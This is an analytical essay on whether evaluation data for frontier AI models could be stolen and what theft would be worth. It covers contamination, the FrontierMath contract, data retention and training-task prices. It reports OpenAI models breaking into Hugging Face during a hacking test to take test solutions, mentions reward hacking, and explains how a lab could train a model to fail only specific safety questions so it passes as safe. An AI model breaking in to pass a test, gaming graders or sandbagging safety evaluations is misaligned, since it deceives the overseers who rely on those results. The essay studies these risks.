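# Could hackers or rival labs steal the tests used on frontier AI models?

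## What evaluation data is and why theft might be expected

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers give the model a set of tasks, compare its output with answers they already have, and report a score. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, customers and investors use them to compare products, and companies and governments use some of them to help judge whether a model is dangerous. A score is informative only while the model's developer doesn't have the answers, so testers keep much of their material secret. This secrecy raises the question of whether hackers or a rival AI company would steal the tests used on frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

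Evaluation data is everything a tester needs to run and score a test of a frontier AI model: the questions or tasks, the answers, the scoring rules and code, and the records of past runs.

### One task from question to score

In an invented example of a test task, a public library is closed on Sundays, but its software wrongly counts them when calculating fines for late books. The tester gives an AI model a question, made up of the program's code and a librarian's short complaint, and asks it to fix the error.

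The tester also has an answer key, which is a reference answer or working solution for the task. Here it is a repair that a human programmer wrote. Many different repairs could be correct, so comparing the model's text with the programmer's would be too strict. The tester uses a scorer, which is whatever decides if an answer passes. In this case, the scorer is a small program that runs the repaired software on cases with known results. For example, a book due on Friday and returned on Monday should incur two days' fine, and a book returned on time should incur none. The model passes if every case comes out right. The tester repeats this on a few hundred other tasks and reports the share that the model passed. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

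The library task imitates SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the same parts: a problem text, a human-written fix known as the gold patch, and two groups of hidden checks, one for the repair and one for whatever worked before. Simpler tests also pair problems with answers. In *Inspect*, free testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a dataset is typically a table with a column of inputs and a column of targets. One sample input describes someone moving boots from a bathtub to a pantry and asks where the boots were at the beginning. The target is "bathtub". A second AI model can score answers that run to several sentences.

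In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues use "content" to mean a benchmark's questions, answer keys, matching rule and method of adding up results. They would keep the content private and publish the "design", meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Some benchmarks also come with solution scripts and written walkthroughs. NIST, the US standards agency, finds these useful for spotting models that pass by a shortcut, and suggests that benchmark developers consider sharing them only on request.

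Some of this content is harder to hide than the rest. The model has to receive the question, and most commercial models run only on their developer's own servers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who uses the developer's ordinary interface sends the questions to that developer in plain text. The answer key and the scorer can stay on the tester's machine, so they are the parts that a developer whose model takes the test would most likely have to steal.

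The scorer matters as much as the key, because scorers are often imperfect. Suppose the hidden checks for the library task call a function named "count_open_days", which the librarian's complaint never mentions. A correct repair that uses any other name would fail, but a developer who had read the checks would know which name to use. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found that in 35.5% of them the checks required specific implementation details and so rejected working repairs.

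### Why a leaked test stops measuring anything

A score on the library benchmark is supposed to predict how a model will handle faulty programs it has not been tested on. A developer with the answers can make the score a less reliable predictor before the test is run, either by training the model on the tasks and their repairs or by privately scoring many trial versions and releasing the one that does best. Training on the tasks is a form of contamination, in which test items or answers enter a model's training data by accident or by design. OpenAI compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise every answer, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

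Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small language models from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of a set of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Scores stayed near zero with ten copies or fewer, then jumped to the maximum at around a hundred. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to those of models that had never seen the test. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models have, so the hundred-copy figure may not apply to them. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found that partial leaks also raise scores. When researchers added between 20% and 100% of a test set to a code model's training data, its score rose almost linearly with the share added.

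Released models show the same damage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four public base models, which are models before their developers have tuned them to follow instructions. After answering a question, some of them wrote out the next questions in the test with the correct answers, none of which were in their input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average of the four over 20 benchmarks, 85.2. When the researchers gave no credit for items it could recite, its average dropped to 68.6, the lowest of the four. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items without having memorized them, but it shows how little the original ranking could be trusted. These leaks didn't require theft, because the leaked benchmarks included well-known public ones.

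The usual defence is a held-out set, which consists of test items that the tester keeps from the developers whose models it scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body within NIST, used two when it examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model matched American models about two months old by its developer's own figures, but CAISI (2026) placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by five percentage points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by sixteen on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published. Contamination could explain such a gap, but so could DeepSeek's freedom to choose which results to report, or the fact that some tests are better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

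### Who holds the secret parts

AI developers have their own test sets. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that the company reports results on both internal and external benchmarks with each model release. One of OpenAI's own tests is GDPval, for which professionals write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the work.

Independent evaluators hold another large share. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the set has 338 problems, twelve of them public, and that OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to a subset. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for skills that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. UK AISI says its test suites took thousands of hours to build, and by May 2024 it was using more than 600 private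 chemistry and biology questions that experts had written for it. In the United States, besides CAISI's work, NIST (2026) announced a programme in July that tests volunteers' models on data the models' makers never see.

METR, a research organisation that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, guards other people's information most closely. It restricts facts about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to each model by an animal codename (METR, 2026). It shares its own tasks more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of that work. A thief might therefore want a developer's release dates more than the test questions. Records of past runs also matter, because a full record of a successful attempt contains a working solution.

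Contractors and freelancers write many of the tasks and so see them first. In *Bounty*, METR offered to pay outsiders for difficult tasks. It told them to keep instructions and solutions off the public web and asked them to switch off their ChatGPT history while they worked. Hosting platforms store the finished files. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that five datasets on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets, held solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two benchmarks of hacking skill.

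A test's author, the evaluator, a hosting company and sometimes a developer can all hold copies of it, so a thief needs to breach only the least secure of them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam for AI models that would reduce the number of parties with access by limiting it to a small committee under conflict-of-interest rules.

### Prestige tests and safety tests

The benefit of stealing a test depends on what the test is for. Capability benchmarks measure skill at mathematics, programming or science, and high scores bring prestige. Truong and colleagues mention that topping a leaderboard can attract attention and investment. Cheating on such a test misleads customers and researchers about which model is better.

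Safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, or whether it has skills that would make it dangerous in the wrong hands. The results can affect whether and how a company releases the model. OpenAI says they inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A company in a hurry to release a model would often want it to score low on tests of dangerous skills. If it had the tests in advance, it could train the model to fail just the questions in a biological weapons test, or to decline the prompts in a refusal test and little else. A dangerous model might then pass as safe, a much more serious error than a wrong leaderboard ranking.

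Some tests belong to both kinds. CAISI counts hacking challenges towards a model's general capability, and the UK institute uses similar challenges to judge how much harm a model could do.

### The argument for expecting theft

Theft here means taking evaluation data without permission, by breaking in, by using stolen credentials or through an insider. It excludes authorised access, where a contract or the testing procedure itself gives a developer the items, and it excludes downloading tests that someone has put on the public web. The case for expecting theft rests on four premises:

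1. The data is valuable to someone other than its holder.
2. An outsider can reach it.
3. Some actor with the skill to take it would accept the risk.
4. A theft would probably become known.

If the first three premises are true, we should expect thefts to take place, and if the fourth is also true, we should expect the public to hear of them. Nobody has publicly established that one AI company stole another's tests or an evaluator's, which would be puzzling if all four premises held.

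How puzzling the silence is depends on how likely the four premises are to be true. If, for illustration, each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about one in four, and the silence would need no special explanation.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability and taken solutions to the test. The models were running as agents, which means they could act in many steps using tools such as a command line. The evidence OpenAI described suggests that the break-in was an attempt to pass the test.

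Each premise needs different evidence. The value of the data depends on how much a stolen answer key can raise a frontier model's score, how much money or freedom to release the model the higher score brings, and how many months pass before testers replace the benchmark. Prices would also help show its value, if anyone has offered such data for sale.

Security audits and holders' own accounts of attacks can help show whether outsiders can reach the data. In August, METR (2026) published an account of two incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers can get in without reaching the tests, so such an account needs to cover both. METR believes its attackers reached no sensitive information.

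The third premise requires a single actor to be both skilled enough and willing to steal the tests. A criminal gang may be both but have no use for a mathematics benchmark, while a rival lab could use one but has a great deal to lose. The relevant evidence is what a lab could obtain by cheaper, legal means, how courts have treated companies that stole comparable secrets, and how AI companies have behaved when they could take other shortcuts.

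The fourth premise is the hardest to test, since undiscovered thefts leave no reports to count. One can check how long holders took to notice the intrusions they found, and whether any law or contract required them to report those intrusions. In one of METR's two incidents, an attacker used a stolen key to run up about $600,000 worth of model usage over three weeks. Copying a file of answers would be much harder to notice than that.

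Outsiders can also look for traces of test content in the models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task in which a model must harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, with hidden checks on the range of each of the four voices. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges, though the instructions contained none of them. Such a trace is evidence that test content got into the training data, but it doesn't show whether the content came from a public web page, a contractor or a break-in. A theft could therefore visibly affect a model's scores without ever being identified as a theft.

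## How test questions reach outsiders without a break-in

A model can contain traces of a test that nobody stole. Its developer may have found the test on a public web page, paid for access to it, or received the questions when an outside tester ran the model on them. Telling these routes from theft requires knowing whether the test's holder let the developer have the material and what uses the holder allowed.

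Accidental publication happens when the holder makes the material public by mistake, for instance by choosing the wrong sharing setting on a document. Authorised access is deliberate but usually limited. A developer might be allowed to score its models on the questions but not to train on them. If it trains on them anyway, it has violated a promise and perhaps a contract, but it didn't need to break in to get the questions.

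### Why testing a model gives away the questions

Suppose the tester wants to try the invented library benchmark on a closed model, whose developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own servers. The tester's program sends the librarian's complaint, the faulty code and some standing instructions to the developer over the internet. Encryption hides the text on the way, but the developer's server has to decrypt it because the model computes its reply from the words themselves. The server then runs the model and sends back a proposed repair for the tester to score.

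The developer has now handled the question, the instructions and the model's attempt, but not the answer key, the scorer or the result. If the model can run commands on the tester's machine, the output of each command also goes to the developer, since the model needs it to choose its next step.

The instructions given with test questions can reveal much about how answers are scored. In FrontierMath, Epoch AI tells the model what type of mathematical object the answer must be, that a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none, and that the submitted code may run for 30 seconds. Epoch AI also publishes these instructions. A developer that stored its customers' requests could search them for the published wording to find the FrontierMath problems. It could then pay specialists to solve the problems, or run its own model many times on each one and keep the most common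 answer.

The developer's terms determine how long it keeps the text. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tests models on abstract puzzles. Its policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires a zero data retention agreement with every company whose models the foundation tests, so that the company stores neither prompts nor replies. The foundation still calls the tasks it sends out "Semi-Private" because it accepts that some may leak over time. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the second version of the benchmark has 120 semi-private tasks and another 120 that the foundation keeps fully private.

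In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days so that automated systems can look for misuse that shows up only across many requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 on those terms. Epoch AI did test Fable 5 on FrontierMath that month. Unless the two organisations had a special arrangement, Anthropic would have kept the private problems under the same terms. Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the retained data, according to a notice quoted in a forum thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. It has since begun to offer some customers temporary zero retention for their "own internal business applications", a phrase that doesn't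 clearly cover benchmark runs.

AI companies may keep questions from safety tests the longest. Anthropic can keep content it flags for up to two years, and reviewers it approves can read it, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Misuse filters are designed to flag questions about making a pathogen or breaking into a server. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in its tests.

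OpenAI offers approved business customers zero retention on its most capable models and says its staff can't see those customers' conversations, except where federal law requires it. An outside tester can't confirm OpenAI's promises or Anthropic's. The records, if there are any, are on the developer's machines, and the reply looks the same whether the server deleted the question or copied it. Both companies are also building systems to scan for misuse without their staff reading the prompts, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither has published an independent audit of its design. A court can also force a developer to keep data, as in 2025, when one ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this didn't affect zero-retention customers because it had never stored their data.

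### The FrontierMath contract

OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath bought it most of the answers as well as the questions.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a math test with problems by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 25.2% on the test. No earlier model had scored above 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. This was the first public sign of OpenAI's connection to the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

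The full terms came out a month later, in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else.

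Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission under the contract to publicly disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. Even then, it didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

Many of the mathematicians didn't know that an AI company was paying for their work. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them, according to a post that The Decoder summarised. Epoch AI was partly responsible, because the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It conceded that it should have done so systematically. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the organisation should have pushed harder for the right to be open from the start.

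Besiroglu also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. OpenAI could still have used the problems to choose between trial versions of a model, but OpenAI's Nat McAleese wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. A written agreement would have been easier to enforce, but it would not have helped outsiders find out whether OpenAI was keeping to it.

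Epoch AI also couldn't check the o3 score at the time, because it was still finalising the 50 withheld problems in January 2025. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, thought Glazer was naive. Romer argued that in a market where the winner takes nearly everything, people only have to believe a false claim until the company pulls ahead, because customers will have no alternative by the time the truth comes out. He also denied that the 50 problems were a real holdout. If Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve them, OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to do the same, or pay the original authors for their solutions. Rival companies would get neither the problem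 statements nor the time to prepare.

Romer's objection to the holdout seems logically right to me, but it shows only that OpenAI could have prepared for the problems, and there is no public evidence that it did.

The present terms are a little stricter. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that when Epoch AI tested the model in 2026, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, a later set of harder problems, OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the shared and withheld parts did not differ significantly in either set. Epoch AI corrected and trimmed the benchmark in June 2026, so these numbers have probably changed.

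A benchmark can accept funding from AI companies without showing them its questions. The ARC Prize Foundation also takes donations from AI companies, but gives its sponsors no access to its secret tasks.

### Would a rival lab need to steal anything?

A lab with OpenAI's contract would have had very little left to steal, because it already had most of the answer key and could have hired people to work out the remaining answers for the easier tiers.

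OpenAI's competitors would receive the questions whenever Epoch AI tested their models, but the contract barred Epoch AI from giving them the solutions. They had no lawful way to get the answer key without OpenAI's consent, which gave them a motive for theft, though perhaps a weak one. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark with 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By the time OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, a developer with a model that strong and a copy of the questions could have produced nearly the whole key itself.

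Epoch AI has since changed how it sells access. Its newer set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of problems that mathematicians haven't solved, so there is no answer key to steal. The valuable part is the scorer, a program for each problem that checks whether a proposed solution works. Epoch AI owns the set outright, and its *About FrontierMath* offers the scorers for sale to any party. Epoch AI has also committed in *FrontierMath* to grant access uniformly and never exclusively. OpenAI was the only buyer when the set launched in July 2026. A rival can buy the scorers too, so it has little reason to break in unless the price is very high or it wants to hide its interest.

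### Scale AI's open documents

Contractors can expose material accidentally. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers, had left client files in Google Docs that outsiders could open. Business Insider's reporters reviewed dozens of public documents related to projects for Meta, Google and xAI. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes the contents as private emails and confidential training materials.

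The report describes training materials, not evaluation data, so it doesn't establish that any test questions or answer keys were in the files. It does show that a contractor working for several competing labs can expose all of their material at once. Outsiders could even edit some of the documents. If one of these had been an answer key, a stranger could have changed the answers, and models that answered correctly would have lost marks. Outsiders could open Scale AI's documents without an attack, whereas attackers breached Mercor, another data contractor, to get at its documents in March 2026.

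### Where theft begins

Some cases are hard to classify. When Epoch AI first tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy on Tier 4, none was available through a programming interface, so it ran the problems by hand in the companies' web apps, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It used all 48 private problems, including the 20 it was withholding from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that Epoch AI later also tested GPT-5.2 Pro through the ChatGPT website.

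OpenAI's servers therefore received the problem statements that Epoch AI was withholding, but not the solutions. Epoch AI sent the problems itself during testing, so this was exposure rather than theft. The three models could also search the web, so a search query might have sent part of a problem to another company. The ARC Prize Foundation leaves web search off for this reason.

If an OpenAI engineer had found those 20 statements in stored chats and added them to a training set, nobody would have broken into anything, because Epoch AI had allowed the company to process the text. "Misuse of authorised access" describes this better than "theft", even if the effect on the score is the same. "Theft" would fit better if the engineer had got the solutions by logging in to Epoch AI's systems with a borrowed password.

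Romer's two suggestions could get OpenAI the same solution, but only one would be theft. OpenAI would take nothing from anyone if it hired mathematicians to solve statements it already had. If it paid a problem's author for a solution that the author had promised to keep secret, that would be theft through an insider, even though OpenAI owns the problem.

A competitor's employee who opened a public link to the Scale AI files would have been reading something published by accident, even if the document's heading said it was confidential. Using a password found in the document to enter a private system would be theft.

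A count of thefts leaves out the questions that developers receive during tests, the answers they get by contract and the files that contractors leave unsecured. It also leaves out cases where a developer trains on questions it had promised to delete. Testers may have most reason to worry about those cases, because the developer already has the text and there is no intruder to catch.

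## What stolen evaluation data would be worth

Someone who had copied a benchmark could train a model on the answers, privately score many versions of a model and release the best one, use the tasks and scoring rules as ordinary training material, or prepare a model to pass a safety test. The answers to a mathematics benchmark may lose their value within months, but a lab that trains on the tasks may end up with a better model.

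### Training on the answers

Suppose a lab steals 250 of a benchmark's 300 items, along with their answers. Without training on them, its model would score 40%, failing 150 of the stolen items. If training on the answers lets it pass half of those 150, its score on the stolen items rises to 70%. It still scores 40% on the other 50 items, so its overall score is 65%. If training lets it pass only a sixth of the 150, it scores 50% on the stolen items and about 48% overall.

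The gain in score is the share of the benchmark that the lab stole, times the share of items its model fails, times the share of those failures that training fixes. A test that models already do well on is therefore hardly worth stealing. If the model would score 90% without the stolen data, fixing half its failures among the same 250 items would add only about four points.

In at least one experiment, training on the test items eliminated a little under a fifth of a model's failures, much closer to a sixth than to a half. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 10,000 ordinary samples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary samples and no test items. The gains were uneven, with the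 score rising from 22% to 40% on AIME25, a set of contest mathematics problems, but not changing on AMC23, another contest set. A version trained on 1.2 million ordinary samples and no test items averaged 61.2%, higher than the version trained on the tests.

A frontier lab might get more from the same answers. Schaeffer and colleagues experimented with even smaller models and found that the larger ones benefited more from any given number of copies of the test. A lab could also repeat the answers more than three times. It would probably do best to add them late in training, because models can forget. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark answers early in a training run and found that the effect faded as training continued, though with 144 repetitions it was still statistically significant at the end.

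A lab that trails on a benchmark people still watch would gain the most from stealing the answers. But it would have to train each new model on them again, and they would be useful only until testers moved on to another benchmark.

### Choosing the version that scores best

A lab with the answers and the scorer can also raise its score without training on anything it stole, by testing several versions of its model on the stolen items and submitting the best one. Suppose it has ten trial versions, each with a true score of 40%. Some will do better than others on those 250 items by luck. If their results were independent, the best of the ten would typically score about 45% on the stolen items and 44% on the whole benchmark. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

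*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same effect on public leaderboards and calls it the winner's curse. A leaderboard ranks noisy estimates of ability, so the top model was probably lucky as well as good, and its score overstates its ability. The paper recommends that developers claim a record only if their lead is larger than this effect. Three or four points can decide first place when the best models are close, so this use of stolen data suits a lab that is already near the top. It also leaves no memorised answers in the model for outsiders to find.

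The luck applies only to the version the lab picked, so the lab has to repeat the exercise for its next release. Some of the benefit may be real, though, because if the ten versions differ in ability, a good test helps the lab pick a better one.

### What a high score earns

Stealing test data to raise a model's score is worthwhile only if the higher score brings in customers, investment or attention. Record scores certainly bring attention. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2025), every few months they get a new model "anointed AI champion". The piece criticized this pattern and warned business leaders against choosing a model by leaderboards alone, which implies that some do, but it doesn't measure how many.

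Usage data are better evidence. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on an index of eight benchmarks with their usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers use hundreds of models. Programmers mostly chose models near the top of the index, but people who wanted translation or role-play mostly used much weaker ones. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same index score, yet they handled under 30% of the text on OpenRouter. If customers chose models on scores and price alone, open-source models should have had a far larger share.

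New models don't seem to take many customers from rivals either. According to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, demand moved away from its own Sonnet 3.5, with little or no drop for other companies' models. Older models often keep their users, even on OpenRouter, where switching is easy.

Other studies do find that quality has commercial value. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) of OpenRouter usage, concluded that many users will pay a premium for a more capable model. Caoui (2025) used blind comparisons, in which people judge two answers without knowing which model wrote them, and found that perceived quality correlates closely with benchmark performance. But both studies are about models that really are better. People in a blind comparison see only the answers, and memorising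 a mathematics test would not improve a model's answers to everyday requests.

None of these studies separates the effect of a score from the effect of the ability behind it. A researcher could try to separate them by comparing a model's sales before and after someone exposed its published score as false. Without such a study, the evidence that a false score brings in lasting revenue is weak.

The best commercial argument for cheating is probably that a high score persuades customers to try a model. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and that most of the others sent over 90% of their usage to a single model. A company whose model a customer tries first might therefore keep that customer, provided the model is good enough. This would matter more to a little-known company than to OpenAI or Google, whose models most buyers have already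 tried.

There is less evidence on investment. MIT FutureTech reports that yields on long-dated bonds have tended to fall after major model releases, which suggests that financial markets react to them. This doesn't show that a few extra points on a benchmark help a company raise money, though they might if investors can't judge the model for themselves.

### How long a score stays valuable

Testers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models, roughly the definition in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). A stolen answer key to a saturated benchmark is almost no use for raising a score. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) used a cruder threshold of 80% accuracy and found that at least one family of models had passed it on nearly all the reasoning benchmarks released before 2025.

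In robotics, *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) found that benchmarks that were hard at release saturated 7 to 21 months later. On the newest benchmark, RoboDojo, the share of tasks the best system was expected to complete at least half the time rose from 11% to 44% in four months.

Programming benchmarks have moved about as fast. Scores on SWE-bench Verified climbed from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year, according to a figure from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that the AI Accelerator Institute cites. At roughly that pace, the 25-point gain in the 300-item example equals seven or eight months of legitimate progress, and the eight-point gain about two and a half. The lab would lose part of that time to training and releasing the model.

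A lead of a few months may still be worth having. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter typically holds its position for only a few months, so a lead gained by cheating might last about as long as one gained honestly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats it as an open question whether benchmarks are becoming obsolete faster than they used to, because answering it would require dated score histories and an agreed definition of when a benchmark stops being useful.

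### Tasks and rubrics as training material

Stolen tasks may be worth more to a lab for training its models than stolen answers are for raising a score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. Each task needs a prompt, a grader, and often some software for the model to work in, and many benchmarks consist of the same parts. With the invented library task, a lab could have its model attempt the repair hundreds of times and use the hidden checks to score every attempt, without needing the programmer's repair.

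When a program can't check an answer, a second model can grade it against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. A lawyer might spend hours writing the rubric for a legal memo, and a lab that stole the rubric could use it to grade any number of attempts.

For a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks. Interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though complex software tasks can, in rare cases, cost $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A working replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a product as complex as Slack. The post also cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year.

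At those prices, the 250 stolen tasks would cost between $50,000 and $500,000. Sellers charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights, which would bring the top of the range to $2.5 million. That is 0.25% of a billion-dollar budget, so a leading lab would save very little by stealing one benchmark. A contractor's whole stock could be worth much more. A stock of 20,000 tasks would cost $4 million to $40 million at the non-exclusive rate. Mercor, the contractor that attackers breached in March 2026, is among the companies that sell such environments.

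The purchase price may understate what a good task is worth to a lab. Barber and Denain quote an estimate by Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. Mechanize argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a lab that spends much less than $500 on a task will waste expensive computing on poor tasks. Mechanize has an interest in high prices, but it makes sense to compare the price of a task with the cost of computing.

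Much of the work goes into the grader. The interviewees' main concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. One founder said checking a grader for such loopholes takes "many many iterations". A thief who stole a well-tested grader would not have to repeat that work.

Customers also seem to want environments mainly for training. An employee at one startup estimated that customers wanted them for reinforcement learning 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking. This is one person's impression of one company's orders, but it fits the size of the reported budgets.

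A training task is useful while the model sometimes passes it and sometimes fails. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, and a lab might drop a task once the rate reaches about 70%. A stolen benchmark could therefore be useful for training a strong model only briefly. But what the model learned might carry over to other tasks and could remain useful to customers after the benchmark had gone out of use. The lab's model would also score higher on the stolen test, even if it had never trained on the reference answers.

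A trailing lab has more to gain from stolen evaluation data than a leading one. One founder said that trailing labs tend to prefer training on examples of good work because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. Records of past runs may be the most valuable stolen data for such a lab, since it can train its model to imitate the successful runs.

Theft is a poor substitute for a supplier, though, because the thief gets a fixed stock of tasks and nobody to repair the faulty ones or write harder ones. According to another founder, labs mainly pay the big contractors for people who can start producing new tasks quickly. The victim may lose more than the thief gains, since a lab that paid four or five times the ordinary price to keep its tasks from competitors loses that exclusivity as soon as a competitor has a copy.

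### Passing a safety test

Tests of dangerous capabilities can be valuable to a criminal or a hostile government, even one that has no AI model. To find out whether a model could help make a biological weapon, experts have to write questions about the difficult steps and record the right answers. The questions suggest which steps the experts consider hardest, and the answers may explain how to get past them. A hacking test can contain working attacks on real software. Such material could remain dangerous long after testers had replaced the benchmark.

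An AI company would want the tests so that it could train a dangerous model to pass as safe. Without them, it could train the model to do badly at biology in general, but then customers who work in biology would have no use for it. With the stolen questions, it could train the model to do badly only on those questions and keep those customers. The company would benefit for as long as it sold the model, unless someone tested it again with other questions.

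How much a company would gain from stolen tests depends on what happens to a model that does badly. In the United States, the government's influence over releases has so far been largely informal. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day review but gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Later that month, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer.

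The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. A company that doesn't know which results would worry officials can't be sure what it would gain from a stolen test.

Three proposals in Congress would make stolen evaluation data more valuable if they became law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

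Developers would gain most clearly from cheating under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on 3 December. They would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. If a leading model stays on top for only a few months, a delay of two or three months could use up most of that time. A stolen test that prevented the delay would be worth far more than one that only improved a mathematics score.

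The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its three sponsors published an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, so a bad result could delay a company's own research as well as its sales. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would make cheating on the tests less attractive, because a model that has learned to fail a few hundred questions can still do harm after release. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

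Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent testers but would set no binding federal safety standards. Without a fixed standard, a company would find it harder to know what it had to fake. The government could still block a model it considered dangerous, so a stolen test might help a company avoid attracting attention.

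## Cheaper routes and legal penalties for a rival lab

A rival lab that wants a better score has several options short of theft. It can train on material that resembles a public benchmark, publish only its good results, order new tasks from contractors, hire people who know how a competitor works, or train on the outputs of a competitor's model. Most of these are legal, and labs that broke a rule have mostly faced little punishment. A break-in makes sense only for a lab that wants something it can't get in these ways.

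### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

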